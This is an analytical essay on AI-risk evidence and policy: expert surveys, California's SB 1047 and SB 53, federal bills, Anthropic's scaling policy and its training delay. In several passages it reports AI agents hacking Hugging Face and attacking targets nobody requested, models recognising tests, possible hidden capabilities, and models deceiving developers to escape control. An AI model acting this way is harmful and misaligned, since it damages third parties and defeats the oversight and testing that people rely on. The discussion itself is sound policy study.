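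Incentives can also push people toward the same error. Wladawsky-Berger quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that companies make some of the grandest claims about AI "with at least one eye on marketing". SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. When marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her. People who work on safety need the danger to be real for their work to matter, and academics may resent the attention companies get.

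Agreement between people with opposed incentives is stronger evidence than the same amount of agreement within one group. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than people at leading companies that this would lead to explosive growth. The researchers therefore widely agreed that the subject is serious, but agreed much less about what will happen. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports an even wider split among 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 60% to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

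### The comparison with climate science

People who want governments to act on AI sometimes compare the researchers' concern to the consensus on climate change. Nearly all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, but their number is only a small part of why outsiders have good reason to believe them. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both. Later measurements found the cooling they had predicted, which helped scientists distinguish warming caused by carbon dioxide from warming caused by the sun.

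In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues tested climate models more broadly by comparing 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened afterwards. Fourteen were consistent with the observations once the researchers allowed for actual emissions of greenhouse gases and other pollutants. Separate teams have also measured the warming with thermometers, satellites and boreholes. These methods don't share the same faults, so the teams are much closer to Condorcet's independent voters.

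Nobody has a model comparable to those in climate science that can estimate the probability of extinction from facts about today's AI and has passed tests on earlier cases. Even climate scientists agree much less where their models are weaker. Their usual estimate of the warming from doubling carbon dioxide was 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979, and the range hardly narrowed until 2021. AI researchers answering a survey are closer to climate scientists guessing, before they had models, whether the weather might one day become dangerous.

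Grace largely accepts that the numbers are rough, but gives two reasons to collect them. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which others used to deny. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The first reason is stronger, because a survey can test a claim about what researchers believe. Outsiders can no longer be reassured by the belief that experts have dismissed the danger, even if the experts' estimates of 5% or 10% are very poor measurements of it.

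### Deferring to one person

Many people who worry about AI rely less on surveys than on a few thinkers, above all Yudkowsky. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, questioned this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Garfinkel thought that, given Yudkowsky's record, many readers put too much weight on his confidence in the arguments for catastrophe. Garfinkel did not try to refute the arguments themselves.

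Two of Garfinkel's examples were fairly clear failures. Until about 1999, Yudkowsky expected world-transforming nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. The other examples, including Yudkowsky's trust in arguments from coherent choice and his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson, were more open to dispute.

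Critics of the post replied that Garfinkel had selected Yudkowsky's failures and left out his successes. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the prediction about nanotechnology, and he later rejected much of what he had believed at that age. He had also taken the dangers of advanced AI seriously many years before most researchers did, and some readers thought he had done rather better than Hanson in their debate.

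The complaint about selection is sound. If someone gets 80 of 100 predictions right, a critic can list 20 failures and an admirer can list 80 successes, but neither list shows how often the person is right. A fair audit would set a rule for which predictions to include before checking how they turned out, and would compare the person with others who answered the same questions. Nobody has done this for Yudkowsky, and it would be difficult because he tends to avoid dated predictions. The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad is one of the few direct comparisons, and he did better than Christiano.

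Even a selective list can be informative when its examples closely resemble the current claim. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction was also a confident forecast that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and he reached it mainly by theoretical argument. His youth partly excuses the mistake, since people do learn from such mistakes. But anyone who now defers to his near-certainty needs evidence that he learned from this one, and the outcome of a forecast about superintelligence would come too late to provide it.

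A reader who has studied Yudkowsky's arguments closely needs his track record less, and should avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the arguments alone persuade the reader to give catastrophe a 20% chance, Yudkowsky's belief in them is a reason to go higher only if he probably knows or understands something the reader has missed.

Yudkowsky had defended a general policy of independent judgement five years before Garfinkel's post, in the book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He criticises the habit of thinking "who am I to disagree?" whenever experts or institutions hold another view. He argues that we should first ask whether anyone who knew better would have had the means and the motive to correct the mistake. An investor who notices a share is too cheap can buy it and make money, so share prices are hard to beat. But a central banker gains little personally from choosing a better policy,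 and an outsider who spots the error can't profit by fixing it. Yudkowsky had agreed with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. The bank changed course in 2013, and he thinks the growth that followed vindicated that view.

He also thinks modesty can't be applied consistently, because someone who defers to the experts must first use their own judgement to decide who the experts are. The people who most need to be modest, such as cranks, are the least likely to follow the advice, so the rule may mainly hold back people who reason well.

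Gregory Lewis's *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* made the opposite case in the same year. Lewis suggests keeping two opinions. The first is your own judgement of the arguments, which is useful for discussion and research. The second, for making decisions, is what you would bet on after giving every well-informed person's opinion, including your own, its proper weight. Most people who believe they have seen something the experts missed are mistaken, and they feel much the same as the few who are right.

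Yudkowsky's test weakens the case for deferring to the surveys. Nobody makes money by being right about whether AI will cause extinction, and a researcher who answers 5% loses nothing by being wrong, so there is less reason to defer to the survey median than to a share price. But the test doesn't support Yudkowsky's own estimate, which hasn't been through a market either. Lewis's advice to separate the two opinions seems more useful here, because it lets a researcher pursue an unpopular argument about AI without treating their own confidence as a reliable probability.

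Another of the book's examples shows where independent judgement works best. Yudkowsky's partner suffered from winter depression, and the light boxes that doctors recommend had not helped enough. He found no study of much brighter light, so he hung more than a hundred bright bulbs in their home, and he reports that it seemed to work. The bulbs cost a few hundred dollars, and the couple could see within one winter whether they helped.

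## California's AI safety bills: how much evidence a law should wait for

Legislators who regulate advanced AI may wait many years to learn whether they were right, whereas Yudkowsky could test his light bulbs in one winter. Their laws also bind people who disagree with them. In California, these difficulties led to a dispute about how much evidence such a law needs. State senator Scott Wiener wrote two AI safety bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first in September 2024 and signed the second, which was milder, a year later.

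### What SB 1047 would have required

The first bill, SB 1047, was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon that AI helped someone make, or at least $500 million of damage from an AI-driven cyberattack on a power grid.

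Before training such a model, a developer would have needed protection against theft, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety plan explaining how the developer would test for danger. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would have banned release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It would also have required a yearly independent audit. For the most serious violations, the state could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence.

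The bill did not say how probable a harm had to be before the risk was unreasonable. American courts have long handled this question in negligence cases, and Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. On Hand's rule, someone is careless if they skip a precaution when:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

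If a $1 million safeguard would prevent $500 million of damage, a company should adopt it whenever the chance of that damage is above 0.2%. A developer could therefore be at fault for ignoring an unlikely danger. But applying this rule requires a probability, and nobody had a reliable one for AI catastrophes.

Supporters of SB 1047 relied largely on expert judgement. They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, who warned that powerful models might soon help people make biological weapons. Opponents included several California Democrats in Congress, who said there was little scientific evidence that AI would cause mass casualties. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* also lists the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the critics.

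The few experiments were inconclusive. In a classroom exercise at MIT in 2023, chatbots helped students identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and described how someone might make them, but the exercise had no comparison group of students using only a search engine. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND reported that teams planning a biological attack with a chatbot did not produce significantly better plans than teams with only the internet. RAND's result is the better evidence about the chatbots of 2023, but it is much weaker evidence about their successors, which the bill was meant to cover.

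### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he would not accept a solution that wasn't based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected to judging a model's danger by its size, because a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, and the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model even if people used it only for basic tasks.

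Responding in a statement from the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also rejected the suggestion that it had no basis in empirical evidence, saying that leading AI experts had helped to write it. Neither reply is very strong, because a law can be too strict about harmless models and too lenient about dangerous ones, and experts can help write a bill without having measurements to support it.

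A more serious problem with Newsom's own position was that he didn't say what a trajectory analysis would contain. The closest example is probably METR's measurement of the length of tasks AI can complete, which came out six months after the veto. A trend like that shows how quickly AI's abilities are growing, but not how likely AI is to kill large numbers of people. If Newsom wanted evidence about abilities, he had good reason to expect it soon, but direct evidence of catastrophic harm might not arrive until the first catastrophe, and he had already said that waiting until then was too late.

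### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead a working group on how to regulate the most advanced models. By the time the group reported in June 2025, OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added protections to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The working group thought the evidence of catastrophic risk had grown but was still inconclusive.

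The group argued that evidence for policy includes simulations, theory and comparisons with history, as well as harm that has already happened, and it did not advise the state to wait. Its example was that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The example makes predictions about AI look better supported than they are, because physicists can calculate an explosion from a theory that has passed many tests. The group's practical advice depended less on predictions. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be free to test models, and that someone collect reports of accidents. Li co-led this work after criticising SB 1047, which makes the recommendations somewhat more persuasive than if they had come only from the bill's supporters.

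Wiener used the recommendations in a new bill, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office (2025) stressed that the working group's report was an empirical, science-based analysis. In an earlier release from the California State Senate, Wiener had said the bill would write into law promises that AI companies had already made.

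| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Companies publish and follow a plan of their own |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
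| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% to 30% of the cost of training computation | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, although Newsom had objected to judging models by their size. He presumably minded this less in a law that mostly requires companies to publish information. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report dangers, as SB 1047 would have.

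*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the new bill "very light-touch". It also lists what Wiener had recently given up to satisfy opponents. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030 and had a maximum penalty of $10 million. No new finding about AI explains these cuts, and the working group had recommended independent assessment. The two bills therefore differ because of political bargaining as well as the state of the evidence.

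### Are the risk estimates too unreliable to use?

Two months before the veto, Narayanan and Kapoor published a more careful argument for distrusting predictions of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they considered three ways to justify a probability and argued that none works for extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of crashing from the records of a reference class, meaning a group of similar drivers. Extinction from AI has no obvious reference class. People have compared the risk to the extinction of animals after humans arrived and to earlier technologies that turned out fine, and their estimates depend almost entirely on which comparison they choose.

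A good theory can make up for a lack of records. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth because they understand orbits and have counted the asteroids, but nobody has a tested theory of how advanced AI will behave.

The remaining option is personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at estimating very small probabilities. The Brier score illustrates why. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster says c, the error adds (c − p)² to the forecaster's average score. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 0.01% has overstated the risk a hundredfold, but this adds only about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a forecaster could make this mistake repeatedly and still have an excellent record.

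Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should ignore these estimates and choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They add that a democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Scott Alexander had criticised a cruder version of this argument in 2023, in a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. He used the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the reasoning that things will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship approaching, nobody could calculate the chance that it was hostile, but that wouldn't be a reason to relax. Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit this fallacy, because they never say that the risk is low.

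Their rule nevertheless has a similar effect. Some precautions, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, are worthwhile only if there is a real chance of catastrophe. A government that adopts only policies that would be worthwhile without that chance will reject all of these precautions, just as it would if it knew the risk was negligible, even if it never estimates the probability.

The objection about reliability also applies to the critics of SB 1047, who predicted that it would drive companies away and discourage people from sharing models freely. Governments have more experience with the harms of regulation than with existential catastrophe, but nobody had a good reference class for estimating what would be lost by slowing down a technology that might transform medicine.

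Even poor estimates can be useful when the decision is the same across their whole range. A modest testing requirement may be sensible whether the chance of extinction is 0.38%, as the tournament's superforecasters estimated, or 3%, as its AI experts did. Legislators considering such a requirement therefore don't need to know which group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the true chance may be far below both estimates. Their argument is strongest against expensive or coercive policies that are justified at 3% but not at 0.01%.

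### When demanding evidence causes delay

Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the working group's report, also led a group of researchers who published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in the journal *Science* in 2025. They want governments to base AI policy on scientific evidence and to use policy to produce more of it. For example, governments could encourage companies to test models before release, protect independent researchers who look for faults, and monitor harm after release.

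In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that if legislators wait for the same high standard of evidence about every risk, they will systematically neglect new ones. Researchers can most easily document harms that are already happening and simple to count. They can't do this for a new kind of harm, and the companies that might cause it control access to the models and much of the relevant information.

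Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have called for more evidence to avoid regulation. By the 1950s there was strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies, whose own research supported this, spent years telling the public that the science was unsettled. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more research, but not to assume that any particular demand is dishonest. Several critics of SB 1047 were academics without an AI company to protect.

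Historical examples can also mislead if people choose only cases where waiting was a mistake. In 1977 the US Congress required warning labels on products containing the sweetener saccharin, because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. Scientists later found that the tumours came from a process that doesn't occur in people, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2000. A fair test of early regulation would need a list of alarming technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, and neither Casper and colleagues nor the working group had one.

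The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads with the support of about 30 governments, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". The 2026 edition explains that AI's abilities improve quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. It also notes that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a few more years of testing may settle less than legislators hope.

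Casper and colleagues disagree with Bommasani and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues conclude that AI regulation should first aim to find out more about the risks, and they recommend measures such as registering models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. The two groups still disagree about what governments should do while that evidence is being gathered. More evidence can't settle this, because the answer depends on how bad it would be to regulate too early or too late.

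### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard

The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about science in general in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison needs much more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

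A simple formula expresses the idea. Let A be the harm from accepting a claim that is false, and R the harm from rejecting one that is true. If those are the only costs, it makes sense to accept the claim when:

probability of the claim > A / (A + R)

If wrongly calling a drug safe would be as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe, any probability above 50% that it is safe is enough to call it safe. If wrongly calling it safe would be 999 times as bad, that probability has to be at least 99.9%.

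This explains how both sides of the debate over SB 1047 could be partly right. Opponents said that nobody had shown advanced models to be dangerous, and supporters said that nobody had shown them to be safe. If there were a 5% chance that a model would help someone cause mass casualties, we would have little reason to believe that it would, but the risk would still be far too high to release it on the assumption that it wouldn't.

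Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. The same batch of vaccine might be safe enough for cattle but not for children, so no single standard of acceptance would suit every user. Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted that 5% is the right figure, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough.

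Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's case in 2000 by looking at decisions that scientists make long before they report a probability. In her main example, research into whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers showed tumours. Whether someone counts a borderline slide as a tumour may depend on whether they worry more about missing a poison or about needless regulation. People who test AI face a similar choice when a model fails a test it should have passed, because they have to decide whether it made a mistake or was hiding what it can do. An official who reads only the final probability won't know how the testers handled the doubtful cases.

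Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth aiming for, even if nobody can achieve it completely. Douglas herself thinks that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but must never count as evidence. The possibility that AI will kill everyone is a good reason to investigate the claim and take precautions, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

People often guard against events they don't expect, as when a homeowner buys fire insurance. Similarly, legislators could require AI companies to keep a working shutdown system because they see a 2% chance of needing it. They wouldn't have to tell voters that catastrophe is likely, which would be wrong. For the same reason, opponents can't defeat the requirement just by showing that catastrophe is unlikely.

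This reasoning needs limits, because if the harm is large enough, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any precaution. One limit is that the precaution must reduce the risk. Another is that any dangers it creates count against it. These dangers matter little for a rule about keeping records but a great deal for a ban on building a technology.

### Laws that produce evidence

Laws that require testing and reporting are attractive because people can support them without agreeing about the risk. They cost relatively little and would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small, so they largely satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's rule. They may also help later legislators decide whether stricter laws are necessary. But a reporting law produces useful evidence only if the reports would be different in a dangerous situation than in a safe one.

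SB 53 is weak in this respect. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that companies must report, and three of them require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. SB 53 would probably require a company to report such an attack only if the AI had also deceived its developer in this way, or if the attack had injured people or done immense damage. SB 1047 would have covered any case where a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

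The bill that Newsom vetoed for lack of evidence would therefore have produced more evidence than the one he signed. Narrow rules have some merit, since the working group had warned that reporting systems can fill up with trivial cases. But aviation safety depends heavily on reports of near misses, because crashes are too rare for investigators to learn everything they need from them. AI catastrophes should also be too rare for that.

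By Bayes' rule, a year without reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety when the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Suppose that under a narrow definition, the chance of a reportable incident in a given year is 20% if AI is becoming dangerous and 2% if it isn't. A year without reports then favours safety by a likelihood ratio of 0.98 to 0.80, or about 0.3 bits. Under a broader definition, the chances might be 80% and 10%, and a year without reports would favour safety by 0.90 to 0.20, or about 2.2 bits. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of incidents in 2027. If it lists none, that should reassure people very little.

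Companies may also fail to report. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company it could apply to. Employees who work on safety are protected if they report problems themselves, but Wiener removed this protection for contractors during the negotiations.

Newsom has since signed SB 813, which partly restores what SB 53 left out. It sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models from January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Participation is voluntary, and companies that expect good results have the most reason to take part, so favourable assessments will provide little evidence about the companies that stay away.

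Even complete information doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. A coalition of advocacy groups made this complaint in a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by coalition member ARI (2026). It argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that audits must be compulsory and independent. The argument is strongest if the first clear warning comes only weeks before the harm, because somebody must then already have the power to act. With years of warning, legislators can wait for the reports and then pass stricter laws.

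### The standard in the federal bills

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed letting the government block dangerous AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three such proposals, none of which has become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI. All three go well beyond SB 53 because the government could act before anyone was harmed, but they differ in who would have to prove what.

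Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a lack of evidence that the model is safe would count against release. This is Rudner's standard for drugs, and it makes sense if wrongly approving a model could do far more harm than wrongly delaying one.

The FRONTIER Act began with a standard closer to the opposite. In the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN reported. Companies could otherwise continue, so a lack of evidence favoured them. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), that version also required incident reports and independent review, which would have helped the government gather the evidence it needed. But a government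 that has to wait until a catastrophe is imminent may have very little time to prevent it. Trahan's revised version is still the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see evidence that companies might otherwise not disclose. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times in that period, so the evaluators would be studying systems very different from those legislators had in mind.

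Some of SB 1047's other requirements have also returned. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, fifteen months after California dropped the same idea.

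Licensing forces a regulator to decide what test results are good enough to approve a model, and how far to trust them if the model can recognise a test. Requiring proof of safety that no developer can provide would amount to a ban, but if passing today's tests is enough, the regulator may approve a model whose dangers those tests can't detect.

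## Delaying or banning development under disagreement

A company or government can slow AI development even when nobody can show whether a system is safe or dangerous, but it needs a rule for when to slow down and when to continue. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold the company had set earlier. In November 2026, it delayed a model although no particular test or accident had prompted the delay. A public statement from October 2025 calls for a much stronger measure, a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

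### Safeguards that depend on a test

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific protections in place if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Such commitments were meant to prepare for risks that models did not yet pose, without slowing development unnecessarily.

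People who disagree about the risk can still agree to such a promise, because they only have to agree on what response would be sensible if the ability appeared. Suppose the response would cost $10 billion. For a sceptic who thinks there is a 1% chance that the ability will ever appear, the expected cost is $100 million. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% can also accept the promise, because they expect the protections to be there when they are needed.

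Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was built on promises of this kind. One threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried, but Anthropic had not determined whether it crossed the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for stricter protections, so it applied them as a precaution.

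The protections included separate AI models that watch conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model, so that it would have more time to catch anyone stealing the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* gives a second reason for acting early, which was to practise using the protections before they were needed. The company could remove them if later tests were reassuring.

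This was a good decision on the evidence Anthropic had. The filters needed only moderate extra computing and would sometimes block a legitimate question, whereas leaving them out might have contributed to mass deaths. But it was an easy case, because these drawbacks were small and the company could still release the model.

The tests did not become much clearer afterwards. When it revised the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. The company had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such trials finish.

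If a dangerous model would certainly pass a test and a harmless one would pass it 80% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.25. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous should raise that to about 24% after a pass. A threshold needs a test with a much higher ratio, or the decision will depend almost entirely on what the company believed before the test.

The other weakness is that the company can change the promise. The original policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 revision dropped this and turned some of the stronger protections into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the previous version had already let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without similar ones. Anthropic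 argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also acknowledged that the old policy discouraged it from announcing that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force it to take very expensive measures.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The metaphor somewhat supports the earlier, stricter policy, because Ulysses had his sailors tie him up knowing that the Sirens would make him want to change his mind. A company that expects pressure from competitors has a similar reason to bind itself.

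In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred that the company say honestly what it would do. They are probably right about honesty, but their argument implies that the promise to pause had not been worth much.

Anthropic also changed some of its thresholds. An earlier threshold for AI research was a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had made the risk acceptable. The February version replaced this with a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By August the company had updated the threshold again, along with the one for new biological and chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *Risk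 Report* (2026). METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled used a different baseline, but it is close enough to February's wording for the exact definition to matter. Revising a threshold may be an honest correction, but outsiders can't rely on a threshold if the company may move it whenever a model gets close.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests asking what people would have promised in 2020. It argues that they would have agreed to pause if AI seemed to deceive people or fake good behaviour, and that this has now happened. This is a useful check on shifting standards, but nobody wrote these promises down in 2020, so their supporters can choose them knowing what has happened since, like Lipton's archer who paints the target after shooting. A threshold binds a company better if someone outside the company keeps the definition and runs the test.

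### A delay without a specific warning

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying them to prevent later failures to learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment.

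He had changed his mind about speed because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack in the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the entire internet.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident or concern prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months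 ahead of Chinese ones.

Anthropic is using the time to improve its training data and protect its models from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to develop more capable ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented all the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He accepts that self-regulation is not enough and wants a law that makes every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

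The AI Futures Project modelled how far these measures would postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these medians:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks later | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
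| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

The six-week delay shrinks to a few days largely because research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because Lifland assumes that Anthropic would apply it repeatedly, as each model helps to build the next. He thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and the ranges around all these medians are wide. The medians also measure only time, so they leave out any gains in safety. If 100 more people working on safety find a serious fault by January, the delay will have been worth far more than three days.

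It also appears to have cost Anthropic little. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading has many causes, but investors evidently didn't expect the company to lose much.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and Amodei believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. This is a serious gap in a policy of delay, because without a stated test the company can decide in January that it has done enough, and outsiders have no standard for judging that decision.

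Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety will take. He expects alignment to need many more years, longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks a safe delay requires an international agreement. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If China refused, the group thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. In July the group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

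### Waiting until scientists agree

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio as well as people with opposing politics, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama.

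The statement leaves open whose agreement would count. Survey estimates of the risk vary widely depending on who answers, so a ban that only safety researchers could lift would probably last much longer than one that AI researchers in general could lift. People at the leading companies have seen the strongest models, but many of them would profit if the ban ended.

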